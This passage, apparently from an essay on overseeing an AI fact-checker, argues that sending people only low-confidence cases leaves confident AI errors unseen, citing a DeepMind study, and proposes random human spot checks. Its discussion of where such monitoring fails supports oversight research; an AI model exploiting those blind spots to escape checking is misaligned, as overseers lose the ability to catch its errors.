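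The argument from blind spots also conflicts with the one method that has worked, which is to send people only the low-confidence cases. That method keeps people away from the errors that the AI makes with confidence, which a second AI is likely to repeat. In the DeepMind study, the checker made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that went to people. No person would have seen the other 125 or so. If people also checked a random sample of the remaining sentences, about one in 13 would contain an error. They could not simply overrule the checker, because they were less accurate than it was when its confidence was high, but their disagreement could still mark a sentence for somebody to investigate with more time and better sources.
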